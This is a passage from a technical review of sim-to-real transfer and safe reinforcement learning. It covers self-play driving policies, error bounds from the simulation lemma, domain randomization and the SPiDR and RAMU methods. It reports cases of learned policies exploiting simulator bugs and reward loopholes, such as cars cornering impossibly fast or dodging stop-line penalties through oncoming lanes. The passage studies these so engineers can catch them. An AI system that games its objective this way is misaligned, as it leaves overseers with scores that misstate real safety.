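Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then ran the policy, without further training, on three driving benchmarks from other groups. It beat the best earlier result on each, including two built from recordings of real traffic. On one of those two, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios. They judged only five of these collisions to be both the policy's fault and avoidable by it.

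They also report that the policy drove more than 3 million km between incidents in their own simulator. They give a reference figure of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States. The two figures aren't comparable, because the simulated test was made easier. They reduced the noise in the vehicles' motion, and every vehicle was driven by the same policy, set to prioritize safety.

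They used no real vehicle, and they say that nobody can make claims about the physical world without first applying methods for transferring such policies. Their policy also receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles from the simulator, while a real car must estimate them from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) addresses part of this second problem by training on simulated camera images.

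Self-play replaces scripted road users with ones that react, but they react as the policy would. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained this way can diverge from human behaviour and may be unable to coordinate safely with people. According to *SHRED* (2026), Gigaflow uses the same steering equations for pedestrians as for cars, although a real pedestrian can turn on the spot.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports a clear example of such divergence. The researchers tried to reproduce the approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they eventually want to use it on a real car. They built 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car from a side road would collide if neither changed speed. No cars collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way, even though the other car faced a yield line. Hiding these lines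 from the policy changed its behaviour in only one scene. The copies of the policy had learned to avoid each other without the priority rule, whereas a human on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

### Why training finds the errors

For any policy π, the simulator's score can be written as

$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)=J_{\text{real}}(\pi)+e(\pi),$$

where *J* is the expected total reward and *e* is the simulator's error for that policy. Training looks for the highest sum. It can raise the sum by finding a better policy or by finding one that the simulator overrates, and nothing in the score distinguishes the two.

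Suppose that every candidate policy would score 50 points in reality, and that the simulator's errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 5. On average, the highest simulated score will be about 62.5 among 100 candidates, 69 among 10,000, and 74 among a million, although the policies with those scores would still score 50 in reality. A simulator can therefore be accurate on average and badly wrong about the policy that scores highest, and searching more candidates makes this worse. Real training is more directed than random sampling, because once it finds an error that raises the score, it can refine the behaviour that exploits that error.

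Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In one, Karl Sims evolved swimmers in a simulator that used Euler integration, a simple way to calculate motion in small time steps. Some of the creatures twitched small body parts very quickly, which made the calculation errors add up and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The mathematics shows why twitching paid. In the simplest version of the method, the energy of an oscillating part is multiplied at each step by

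$$1+(\omega\,\Delta t)^2,$$

where ω is the frequency and Δ*t* the length of the step. When ωΔ*t* is 0.01, the part gains 1% in energy over 100 steps, which nobody would notice. When the part oscillates ten times faster, its energy becomes 2.7 times as large over the same 100 steps.

Go-Explore illustrates how common exploitation can be. Montezuma's Revenge has a little-known bug that lets a player stay in a treasure room where valuable gems keep appearing. Of 100 runs of the first phase, 57 solved the first level, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring route used the bug. Ecoffet and colleagues had to remove these routes before the second phase.

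The Tartu group's simulated cars took sharp bends at impossible speeds because the simulator put no limit on the tyres' grip. A car on a bend of radius *r* needs a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*r*, and its tyres can supply at most μ*g*, where μ is the friction coefficient. At 20 m/s on a 10 m bend, it needs 40 m/s², about four times the acceleration of gravity. With a friction coefficient of 0.7, its maximum speed on that bend is 8.3 m/s. Sisask and colleagues added a friction limit, drawn at random between 0.7 and 1.3 for each vehicle. This prevents the impossible cornering, but the range excludes wet roads. With a coefficient of 0.4, the maximum speed on the same bend is 6.3 m/s.

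A wrong reward can produce similar behaviour even when the simulator's physics is right. In early work that Lehman describes, Sims rewarded simulated creatures for moving forward, and they evolved into tall, rigid bodies that fell over. A real body of that shape would fall over too, so a better simulator would not have helped. At red lights, the Tartu cars were penalised for crossing a stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars drove around it through the oncoming lane.

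### Noise and transferability

In 1995, Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey evolved controllers for a small two-wheeled robot in simulations with different amounts of noise, then ran them on the real robot. The robot's behaviour matched the simulation best when the simulated noise was realistic. Noise helps because many ways of exploiting simulator errors work only under precise conditions. For example, a controller that turns when a sensor reads exactly 4.00 cm will fail in training if the reading varies by a few millimetres. But noise cannot correct an error that is the same in every run. If a simulator has no friction limit, cars can corner impossibly fast however noisy their sensors are.

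In 2013, Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux argued that the controllers that score best in simulation often exploit badly modelled effects, so a high simulated score and good transfer to the real robot conflict. Their method runs a few controllers on the real robot and measures how far each one's behaviour differs from the simulation. It uses these results to predict the difference for untested controllers, then searches for controllers that combine a high score with a small predicted difference. The accuracy of the predictions is limited by the few real tests they are based on, and running those tests on a dangerous machine is itself a risk.

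### How engineers catch it

Anyone who watches the simulation can see the crudest exploits, and a program can check for some of them. It could flag any car whose sideways acceleration exceeds what its grip allows, or any creature that gains energy without using its muscles. The highest-scoring runs are the best ones to check first, as the treasure-room bug shows.

Testing a policy in a second simulator can reveal errors that the two simulators don't share. When Sisask and colleagues moved their policies to CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, early versions steered far too much or too little and made no meaningful progress. They solved this by varying the strength of steering and acceleration by up to 10% in training, without including the variation in the policy's inputs. Gigaflow's results on three outside benchmarks are likewise good evidence that its policy does not depend on the quirks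 of one simulator. They are weaker evidence that it does not depend on simplifications the simulators share. On two of the benchmarks, for instance, variants of the same formula control the other cars.

A worse result in the second simulator does not prove that the policy exploited the first, so someone has to check the recordings. Sisask and colleagues watched 110 red-light violations in CARLA and attributed about 84% to a difference in the rules. CARLA also penalizes a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red. In the other 16%, the cars had used the oncoming lane to avoid the penalty.

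Small exploits of simulator errors are the hardest to find. A policy that relies on the simulated road having slightly too much grip, or on simulated drivers always giving way, looks competent until it meets a real road or driver that behaves differently.

### Transferring the exploration instead

Sometimes engineers know that the final policy trained in a simulator does not work in reality, but they cannot fix the simulator. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the simulator to learn how to explore, then learning the task in the real world. Exploring usually takes less precision than completing the task. A robot may need exact movements to push an object to a target, but almost any push will show how the object slides.

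Their simplest example is like a combination lock. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two possible actions at each step, and the simulator is wrong only about what happens at the end, in a state the robot reaches by choosing the first action 19 times in a row. The best policy in the simulator always chooses the second action, so it never finds the error. A robot that acts at random reaches that state about once in 524,000 (2¹⁹) runs. A policy trained in the simulator to reach it does so on its first real attempt, because the simulator is right about all the steps leading there.

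They prove a general version for a class of problems in which a limited number of features, *d*, describe how the world responds to actions. Let ε be the largest difference between the simulated and real probabilities of what happens next. Exploratory policies from the simulator, combined with random actions, let the robot learn a policy as close to the best as anyone wants if

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{\lambda^*}{64\,d\,H\,A^3}.$$

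*H* is the number of steps, *A* is the number of actions, and λ\* measures how easily policies can reach every feature in the simulator. The number of real runs needed grows as a power of *H*. If the robot starts from the simulator's best policy and adds random actions, that number can grow exponentially. The theorem also assumes that the simulator and reality share the same states, actions and rewards, so it does not cover cases where camera images differ between the two.

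The condition is very strict. With 10 features, 10 steps and 4 actions, λ\* is at most 0.1, and the simulator's probabilities must be right to within about one part in four million. By the standard bound on transfer loss, 2*H*²ε, the simulator's best policy would then lose less than 0.0001 of a possible 10 points. The theorem is about removing this tiny loss and doesn't explain why the method should work when direct transfer fails completely. The evidence that it works in that case comes from experiments.

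In the main experiment, a real robot arm had to push a puck from the centre of a surface to its edge. The policy trained in simulation failed on the real arm, even though its training had included random friction and sensor noise. Wagenmaker and colleagues let it continue learning on the real arm, and it still failed in all six runs. They then trained 15 exploratory policies in the simulator, rewarding each one partly for doing the task and partly for behaving differently from the others. When these policies collected the data on the real arm, the arm learned the task in all six runs. If six of the twelve runs would have succeeded regardless of the method, the chance that those six would be exactly the runs that used the new method is 1 in 924.

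The drawback is that some exploration moves back to the real world. In the version with the proof, half of the real runs follow an exploratory policy up to some step and then take random actions until the end. This is acceptable for a robot arm pushing a puck, but not for a car in traffic. The theorem includes a reward but no safety cost, so it does not limit the harm done along the way. The guide that Yang and colleagues trained to explore widely under a cost limit would explore more cautiously, but only if it still stayed within that limit outside the simulator.

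## Why a policy that is safe in simulation can be unsafe in reality

A policy that stays within its cost limit in the simulator will do so in the real world only if the simulator correctly predicts what follows each action, includes everything that can happen and represents the people involved. If engineers trained the policy in many simulators, the average across them also has to be a fair guide to the real world. The world has to stay as it was when engineers built the simulator. Even then, meeting the limit makes the policy safe only if the cost counts every harm that matters and limiting the average cost is acceptable. Running more simulations reveals only some failures of these assumptions.

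### How small errors add up

Suppose the same policy runs in the simulator and in reality. If each step has a cost of at most *c*ₘₐₓ, the discounted cost of a whole run is at most *c*ₘₐₓ/(1 − γ). With *c*ₘₐₓ = 1 and γ = 0.99, that maximum is 100, which a policy reaches only if it does the maximum harm at every step forever.

The simulator's error at one step is the share of probability that it puts on the wrong outcomes, which statisticians call the total variation distance. If the simulator is certain that a car will stay on the road and the true probability is 99.9%, the error is 0.001. Let ε_T be the average of this error over the steps of the policy's simulated runs, with later steps counting for less, and let ε₀ be the same kind of error for the situations in which runs begin. The errors then accumulate like this:

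1. At each step, reality departs from the simulator's prediction with a probability that averages ε_T.
2. At worst, a departure turns a run with no further harm into one with harm at every later step, which adds *c*ₘₐₓ/(1 − γ).
3. The harm starts one step after the error, so discounting multiplies it by γ for an error at the first step, by γ² for one at the second, and so on. These factors add up to γ/(1 − γ).
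4. A wrong starting situation can do the same damage with probability ε₀ and no discounting.

Together, these steps give the bound

$$C_{\text{real}}-C_{\text{sim}}\le\frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_0+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where *C* is the policy's expected discounted cost. Tangri and Calliess state it in this form, as a version of the "simulation lemma" that Kearns and Singh proved in 2002. With *c*ₘₐₓ = 1, γ = 0.99, ε₀ = 0 and ε_T = 0.001, the right-hand side is 100 × 0.099 = 9.9. A policy that costs 3 in the simulator could therefore cost as much as 12.9 in reality, although the simulator is right 99.9% of the time.

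This is a worst case, reached only if every error turns a harmless run into one that does the maximum harm for ever. Most errors are milder, and some make the simulator too pessimistic. But engineers can't count on the pessimistic errors to cancel out the optimistic ones, because training tends to select policies whose harm the simulator underestimates.

Reality can come close to the worst case. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give an example with only two states. Put in terms of cost, a simulated car stays on the road for ever and costs nothing. The real car has a 0.1% chance of leaving the road at each step, and once off it costs 1 at every step. Its expected cost is 9.0. The classic bound gives 9.9 because it lets the same car leave the road more than once. Lobel and Parr correct this, and for *c*ₘₐₓ = 1 and identical starting situations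 their bound becomes

$$C_{\text{real}}-C_{\text{sim}}\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)},$$

where ε is the largest error in any situation. They prove that no smaller bound is possible. The correction matters little for accurate simulators and a lot for poor ones:

| Error per step | Classic bound (γ = 0.99) | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
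| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.02 | 198, above the possible maximum | 66.4 |

Looking further ahead makes the problem worse. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the classic bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that count. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999, so that late collisions still count, increases the bound for a 0.1% error from 9.9 out of 100 to 999 out of 1,000. Lobel and Parr's version gives about 500 out of 1,000 at γ = 0.999.

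The average ε_T covers only situations that the policy reaches in the simulator. If the policy never skids there, ε_T does not include the simulator's errors about skidding, however large. The bound still holds because it already assumes the greatest possible harm after reality first departs from the simulation. But the error measured for one policy is a poor guide to the error for another policy, which may take the car into situations where the simulator is much less accurate.

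Total variation treats tiny physical errors harshly. If a simulator predicts that a robot will stop at exactly 10.000 m and it stops at 10.001 m, the error is 1, the same as if the robot had ended up in a ditch. As and colleagues instead use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. In their bound, the real cost exceeds the simulated cost by at most

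$$\frac{\gamma\,L_C}{1-\gamma}\times\text{average distance},$$

where *L_C* is the most that the expected future cost can change per unit of distance. With an average error of 1 mm and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 0.1 if *L_C* is 1 per metre, and 9.9 if it is 100 per metre. On an open floor, a millimetre hardly matters. At the top of a staircase, it can decide whether the robot falls, and since *L_C* has to cover every situation, one staircase can spoil the guarantee for a whole building.

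In all these cases, the simulator fails to predict what follows each action. More runs in the same simulator will not reveal this, because they only give a more precise estimate of how safe the policy is in that simulator. Engineers have to compare predictions with real outcomes, which they can do one component at a time by making only part of a test real. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, describes a real vehicle that drives among virtual traffic. Such a test can expose errors in how the simulator models the brakes without putting anyone in the vehicle's path. The survey adds that some simulators give different results when engineers repeat the same test, which makes the gap harder to measure.

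### When the average hides the real world

Domain randomization usually applies the cost limit to the average cost over all the simulators. Suppose the limit is 5, and a policy's cost is 1 in 90% of the simulators and 31 in the other 10%. Its average cost is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 31 = 4, which meets the limit. But the robot will work in a single warehouse, and if that warehouse is like the second group of simulators, the policy's cost there is 31, more than six times the limit.

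An average would make sense if conditions changed at random from one run to the next. It might also satisfy the owner of a large fleet whose warehouses vary in the same way as the simulators, although people in one warehouse out of ten would still face a cost of 31. For a single machine in one place, the 10% describes the engineers' uncertainty about its conditions, and if the unlikely conditions are the real ones, the cost is still 31.

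A policy can meet a limit on average cost across simulators and still be unsafe in the real world. Engineers can often detect this failure in existing runs by checking the cost in each simulator separately, and running more simulations can also reveal it. However, they need enough simulators. If 1% of possible worlds are dangerous, a set of 50 random simulators has a 61% chance of containing none of them, while a set of 300 has a 5% chance.

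Checking every simulator is not enough when all of them are wrong in the same direction. As and colleagues construct a small counterexample. A machine starts in one state and moves after a single action to one of two others, where it stays. The first brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the second brings neither. The probabilities of reaching the costly state are, in one version of the example:

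| Action | Every simulator | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% |
| B | 50% | 60% |

With γ = 0.99, the cost of ending up in the costly state is 99, and the limit in this example is 59.4. In the simulators, action A has a cost of 0.6 × 99 = 59.4, which just meets the limit. A also earns more reward than B, so training always chooses it. In reality, A has a cost of 69.3 and exceeds the limit, while B would have met it.

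The policy in this example breaks its limit in reality because it uses up the whole limit in simulation and leaves no room for error. Averaging over the simulators doesn't cause the failure, since they all agree. As and colleagues prove that a policy can fail this way however close the simulators are to reality. If the difference were 0.1 percentage points instead of 10, the policy would still break its limit, though only by about 0.1 percentage points. A stricter limit in the simulator would leave some room, but to choose that limit, engineers would have to know roughly how large the error is.

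### Rare disasters within the limit

A policy can do serious harm even if the simulator is perfect and the policy's expected cost in reality is within the limit. Suppose the cost function assigns 1 to a scrape and 1,000 to a fatal collision, and the limit is an expected cost of 0.1 per trip, without discounting. A delivery vehicle that never scrapes anything but kills someone once in 10,000 trips has an expected cost of 1,000/10,000 = 0.1, so it meets the limit and counts as safe. A fleet of these vehicles making 10,000 trips a day could kill about one person a day.

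Engineers could raise the cost of a death to a million, which would lower the permitted rate to one in ten million trips. But any finite cost permits some deaths if the limit is above zero. *SteinGate* (2026) makes the general point that a limit on expected cost lets a policy offset rare catastrophes with many safe runs.

Standard algorithms produce this pattern. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) measured the average cost of the worst 10% of runs (the conditional value at risk) in simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25 per run. In one task, a robot had to reach a goal among hazards. Policies trained with CPO, a standard algorithm for learning under a cost limit, had an average cost of 19, but the worst tenth of their runs averaged 139 and accounted for nearly three quarters of the total cost. These policies also did the task poorly, earning a reward of 2.9,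 compared with about 25 for three other algorithms.

Tetteh and Fleming tested nine combinations of algorithm and navigation task. Only CPO on this task met the limit on average, and no combination met it in the worst tenth of runs. An acceptable average can therefore hide bad runs, and the algorithms often exceed the limit even on average.

A stricter limit sometimes helps. In simulated running tasks, where exceeding a set speed counts as a violation, several methods brought the worst tenth of runs under the limit and kept a high reward. In navigation tasks with many hazards, the reward collapsed before the worst tenth came under the limit. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the worst runs are controllable when a policy can reliably be both safe and productive, as a runner can by slowing down a little. They also say that hazards in the navigation tasks may be in places the policy has to go,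 but their experiments don't isolate the cause.

The mistake is to assume that limiting the average harm is acceptable. More simulation can expose the problem if the simulator includes the disaster and engineers look beyond the average. At one death in 10,000 trips, a test of 1,000 simulated trips has a 90% chance of showing no deaths, and about 30,000 trips are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Tetteh and Fleming's test of 100 runs per policy is much too small for disasters this rare. *BCPPO* (2026) points out that rare events also cause trouble in training, because some of the algorithm's cost estimates are then based on little data.

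### Events and harms that nobody modelled

Varying a simulator's parameters only changes things it already models. A wider range of friction would have prepared the braking vehicle for a more slippery road. But if the simulator doesn't model falling objects, no friction value or number of runs will produce a mattress falling off the lorry in front.

If such an event is rare, it hardly affects the error bound, so a simulator can have a very low average error and still omit an event that kills someone. Suppose something falls in front of a car once in ten million steps, which at ten steps a second is about once in 280 hours of driving. Leaving it out of the simulator adds 0.0000001 to ε_T and at most 0.001 to the bound, but a fleet of 1,000 cars would encounter it three or four times an hour.

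Comparing simulators with one another doesn't reveal that a lorry can lose its load, because the lorry keeps its load in all of them. The theory behind As and colleagues' method excludes such cases by assuming that the real dynamics lie within a fixed distance of the average of the randomized simulators. It measures this distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if anything can happen in reality, however unlikely, that none of the simulators allows. To find missing events, engineers need recordings, accident reports or someone who thinks of them. Once they have added an event, the simulator can produce thousands of variations of it.

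Harms can be missing from the cost function too. If a car's cost function counts only collisions, blocking an ambulance for five minutes has zero cost, both in reality and in a perfect simulator. Tangri and Calliess assume that the simulator and reality have the same cost function, so their bound compares only recorded costs. In one of their test tasks, a simulated running robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step above 3.21 m/s and no other cost, so a policy that ran the robot into a wall at 3 m/s would meet any cost limit.

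In these cases, the assumption that the cost counts every harm that matters is false. More simulation can reveal the failure only if the simulator represents the harm and a person notices it. A program that checks the recorded cost will report zero however many runs it examines, and a real trial scored the same way has the same problem. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a similar weakness in tests of AI assistants that judge success by fixed rules, such as whether a database ends in the right state. The results can differ from people's judgments of whether the task succeeded, and the rules don't measure qualities such as trust.

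### Conditions that change

A policy that is safe when first deployed can also become unsafe later. The simulation lemma applies to any two worlds, so it can compare the world at deployment with the world a year later. Suppose the policy's real cost is 3 at first and the limit is 5. With γ = 0.99, the bound guarantees continued safety only while 9,900 × ε_T is at most 2. The probabilities can therefore change by an average of at most about 0.0002 per step, and worn brakes could easily change them by more.

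Changes in how people use the machine also matter. Suppose a company trains its delivery robots for daytime trips and later sends 3% of them out at night. Then ε₀ is 0.03, and the bound allows the expected cost to rise from 3 to 6. The robots might still cope well in the dark, but the original safety argument doesn't cover night trips.

Engineers can simulate changes that they foresee, such as worn brakes or darkness, and find out in advance which ones would make the policy break the limit. But they have to monitor the machine and its surroundings to know which changes have actually happened.

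### People

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues argued that accurate simulation of humans is infeasible for many tasks, and that tasks involving human interaction are the most safety-critical. They thought it particularly hard to simulate how people would change their strategy in response to an AI system. For example, pedestrians who learn that a driverless car always stops might start walking out in front of it. The researchers therefore studied instead how a person could watch the learning system and block catastrophic actions.

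Researchers have since developed several ways to test whether simulated road users are realistic. The simplest is to give a model a recorded scene and measure how far its predicted path is from the real driver's. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) calls this the dominant method but reports growing evidence that its scores correlate poorly with the quality of a running simulation. In a running simulation, each simulated driver continues from where its own earlier actions have taken it, so small errors can build up.

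The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge tests the running simulation instead. Simulated traffic starts from a recorded scene and is scored on how closely its behaviour matches real behaviour in features such as distance from the road edge. Traffic that matches well overall can still include strange individual events. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds separate checks for some of these, including how often simulated vehicles run red lights.

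These tests are useful, but realistic traffic statistics don't guarantee realistic reactions to a new car. The survey of mixed traffic treats them as separate goals. Suppose drivers in the recordings make room for a merging car 95% of the time. A simulated driver that makes room at random 95% of the time matches this figure. But real drivers may make room when they have two seconds to react and be unable to when they have half a second. A policy that always cuts in with half a second to spare would then succeed in 95% of its simulated merges but few of its real ones. Training would reward this policy because cutting in saves time.

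In that case, the simulator doesn't represent people correctly, and more runs with the same simulated drivers would only confirm the 95%. Engineers could try several models of human behaviour to see whether the policy depends on one of them. They could also collect more recordings, but these would show how people respond to the cars already on the road, not to the new policy. Testing a real vehicle among virtual traffic doesn't solve the problem either, because the other drivers are still simulated. On this point, the objection from 2017 still stands. Engineers can learn how people respond to a new policy only by letting people encounter it, and they need some assurance of safety before they allow that.

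## Making the deployed policy conservative

The simplest way to make a policy cautious is to train it under a stricter cost limit than it will have to meet in reality. As and colleagues tried this with a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal without hitting tyres. Lowering the training limit to 7.5 and then to 0 reduced the real car's cost, but not enough to meet the real limit. Their training algorithm also failed to find any policy that met the training limit of 0.

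Another drawback of a stricter limit is that it adds the same amount of caution everywhere. A robot that crosses an open floor and then goes down a staircase needs a margin for error on the stairs and hardly any on the floor. A better method would concentrate the caution where the simulator is least reliable.

### Charging for uncertainty

SPiDR, the method that As and colleagues propose instead, does this with a pessimism penalty. By their bound, the real cost is at most the simulated cost plus γ*L_C*/(1 − γ) times the average Wasserstein distance between simulated and real predictions, where *L_C* measures how steeply future cost changes with distance. The added term is an average over the steps of a run, so engineers can charge for it one step at a time. If each step costs an extra γ*L_C* × distance, the discounted charges add up to exactly that term. A policy that meets the limit in simulation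 with these charges included will therefore meet it in reality without them. (As and colleagues print a charge that is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. It is also safe, but stricter than the bound requires.)

Nobody can calculate the true charge, because that would take the real world's response to every action in every situation. SPiDR uses the disagreement among randomized simulators instead. The cost of a step becomes

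$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\sum_{j}\operatorname{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big),$$

where *s′*₁ to *s′*ₙ are the next states that *n* simulators predict, *j* runs over the components of the state, such as position and speed, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The training goes as follows:

1. Draw simulators at random, as in ordinary domain randomization, and let the policy act in each.
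2. At every step, give the same situation and action to *n* further random simulators and record what each predicts.
3. Work out the variance of the predictions for each component, add the variances up, multiply by λ and add the result to the step's cost.
4. Continue the run from the state that the original simulator produced.
5. Train the policy on these runs with any algorithm for CMDPs.

Suppose a car brakes hard while turning. Four simulators predict that its speed will be 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 m/s, and that it will drift sideways by 0, 0, 0 and 0.2 m. The variances, 0.0125 and 0.0075, add up to 0.02. With λ = 45, one of the weights that As and colleagues used on the race car, the step gets a penalty of 0.9 even though the car has hit nothing. If the car brakes gently and the predictions differ by only a tenth as much, the variance is a hundred times smaller and the penalty is 0.009,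 so training favours gentle braking.

In three simulated tasks, eight simulators per step were enough to keep the policy within its limit, and using 32 slowed training only slightly.

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on the race car and on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car incurred a cost for hitting a tyre, which increased with its kinetic energy at impact, and also for leaving the arena. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 at each step in which any joint came too close to the end of its range, because extreme movements can make its legs collide. They tested each policy in five trials on the car or ten on the Go1.

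On both robots, ordinary domain randomization stayed within the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality, while SPiDR stayed within it in both. The extra caution did little to reduce reward. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward in the move to the real robot. On the race car, SPiDR earned more reward than domain randomization, whose faster policies often overshot the goal.

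With SPiDR, the Go1 completed all 50 trials (ten for each of five trained policies) without falling. That result is still compatible with a fall in about 6% of runs. The trials are stronger evidence that SPiDR outperforms plain domain randomization than that it is safe enough for a machine that could hurt someone.

### What the penalty can miss

The safety theorem requires a penalty at least as large as the true error, and the variance is only a stand-in for that error. As and colleagues prove a link between the two. With high probability,

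$$\max_{\xi} D_W(p_\xi,p^*)\le C_1 v+C_2\,\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{C_3}{n}}+\frac{C_4}{n}.$$

The left-hand side is the largest distance between any simulator and reality for a given situation and action, and *v* is the summed variance. Adding simulators shrinks the last two terms but not ε, which limits how far reality can lie from the average of the simulators.

The proof also assumes that the predictions always differ by some minimum amount. This excludes the method's clearest failure, which occurs when all the simulators' predictions contain the same error, so they match and the penalty disappears. Suppose engineers vary a car's mass and motor strength but give its tyres unlimited grip, as in the Tartu group's early simulator. Every simulator then predicts that the car will get round a sharp bend at full speed. The variance is close to zero, so training treats this as one of the car's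 safest actions, even though a real car would skid off.

One of As and colleagues' simulated tests came close to this. They trained a race-car policy on a model that ignored the forces between tyre and ground, then tested it on one that included them. SPiDR was the only method that met the limit. This is probably because the training simulators' predictions differed most when the car drove hard, which is also when tyre forces matter most, so the penalty for those differences slowed the car when the missing forces mattered. The penalty would not help with a patch of ice on a straight road, where the simulators' predictions would not differ.

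The variance also includes the randomness of outcomes, even when the simulators agree on their probabilities. This causes a problem in As and colleagues' own counterexample to domain randomization, where actions A and B lead to the costly state 60% and 50% of the time in the simulators, and only B meets the limit of 59.4 in reality. If the two possible outcomes are one unit apart, the variance is 0.24 for A and 0.25 for B, so the penalty is slightly larger for B, the safer action. With λ = 30, the best policy still chooses A a quarter of the time, and its real cost is 61.9. With λ = 45, even B exceeds the limit in training, so no policy is allowed. Only λ = 39.6 produces a policy that meets the real limit. The example is contrived, since B's real cost exactly equals the limit, but it shows how sensitive the result can be to λ.

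As and colleagues choose the penalty weight λ partly by trial on the robot. They first measure the typical variance in simulation and pick a range of weights that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. On the robot, they start with the largest weight in the range and lower it until the real cost is close to the limit. The first run is safe only if the starting weight is large enough, which engineers have to judge from what they know about the simulator. Lowering the weight in later runs uses up the spare margin by design, so a little tyre wear could then take the car over its limit.

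In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) independently tested SPiDR on two simulated tasks, and it stayed within the cost limit on one of them. In a task where a robot has to reach goals among hazards, with a limit of 10, SPiDR's average cost in new environments was 11.2, compared with 35.9 for domain randomization. In a driving task with a limit of 20, its cost was 18.5. Han and Feng were testing a rival method, and a larger λ might have brought the first figure under the limit. Still, an engineer who followed the recipe could have exceeded the limit without knowing it.

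### Training for the worst case

A robust CMDP replaces the average over simulators with the worst case. Engineers specify an uncertainty set 𝒰 of possible dynamics and look for a policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{p\in\mathcal U} J_p(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{p\in\mathcal U} C_p(\pi)\le d .$$

It would reject the warehouse policy that met its limit of 5 on average but had a cost of 31 in one simulator out of ten.

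These problems are hard to solve, partly because the worst world for reward may not be the worst for cost. A slippery floor may cause the most collisions, while a sticky one slows deliveries the most. The algorithm has to search for both worlds while the policy keeps changing. According to As and colleagues, Kitamura and colleagues developed an algorithm with guarantees for both safety and reward, and Bossens developed one that trains an adversary against the policy. Such methods are less widely used than domain randomization, in As and colleagues' view, because engineers have to change so much of their training software to use them.

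Planning for the worst case can also make a policy too cautious to be useful. If the uncertainty set includes a road friction of 0.1, a vehicle that can't recognize slippery roads has to leave a 51 m gap everywhere, however rare such roads are. It still has no guarantee at a friction of 0.05.

Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, offer a compromise called RAMU. It considers a distribution of possible models and gives the bad ones extra weight, using a coherent distortion risk measure such as the average of the worst fifth of outcomes. If nine models out of ten predict a cost of 1 and the tenth predicts 31, the plain average is 4, the maximum is 31 and the average of the worst fifth is 16. The plain average would also be 16 if the bad model had a 50% chance of being true instead of 10%. Risk aversion therefore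 amounts to guarding against more pessimistic odds. Queeney and Benosman prove a general version of this equivalence, which lets them train a robust policy without an adversary and with data from a single training environment.

They report that RAMU stayed safe and performed well in a range of altered simulations. As and colleagues found it comparable to SPiDR on several standard simulated tasks and clearly worse on the race-car task, where the mismatch was more realistic. On the real Go1, RAMU followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the others. That comparison puts RAMU at a disadvantage, because As and colleagues used its default settings and trained it without domain randomization. They say that the two could be combined and that RAMU might then transfer better.

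Zubia et al. apply worst-case thinking to the guide and student of Yang and colleagues, in which a guide trained in a controlled environment protects a student that is learning the real task. They make the guide robust by disturbing its actions during training:

$$a=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(s)+\alpha\times\text{disturbance}.$$

The disturbance is either random noise or chosen by an adversary to cause as much harm as possible. A third version instead rewards the guide for varying its actions. The idea is that different dynamics have much the same effect as disturbed actions. For example, a robot that steers left on a slippery floor turns less than expected, as it would if someone had nudged its steering.

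Zubia et al. say that their method provably gives a safe transfer "under mild assumption". There are in fact three assumptions:

1. The controlled and real environments offer the same actions.
2. Engineers can map each real state to a state in the controlled environment without losing any information that affects future cost. In the experiments, this only means removing the readings that locate the goal.
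3. The possible real dynamics lie within some finite distance of each other.

The theorem then states that there is a distance δ such that the guide is safe in every possible real environment if it is safe under all dynamics within δ of the controlled environment and its limit there is at least as strict as the real one.

These assumptions are mild because the difficult requirement is in the condition on the guide. The third ensures only that δ is finite. If engineers measure distance by total variation, for example, it can never exceed 1, so the assumption always holds. It doesn't establish how large δ is, and engineers generally can't work out how much noise α they need to cover it. Zubia et al. point out that if δ is too large, there may be no policy that is safe over the whole distance.

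Their experiments show how much this matters. They tested the guides in simulation under 64 combinations of mass and friction, each between half and one and a half times its original value. The costs for the worst combination were:

| Controlled environment | Cost limit | No noise | α = 0.23 | α = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hazard | 5 | 805 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
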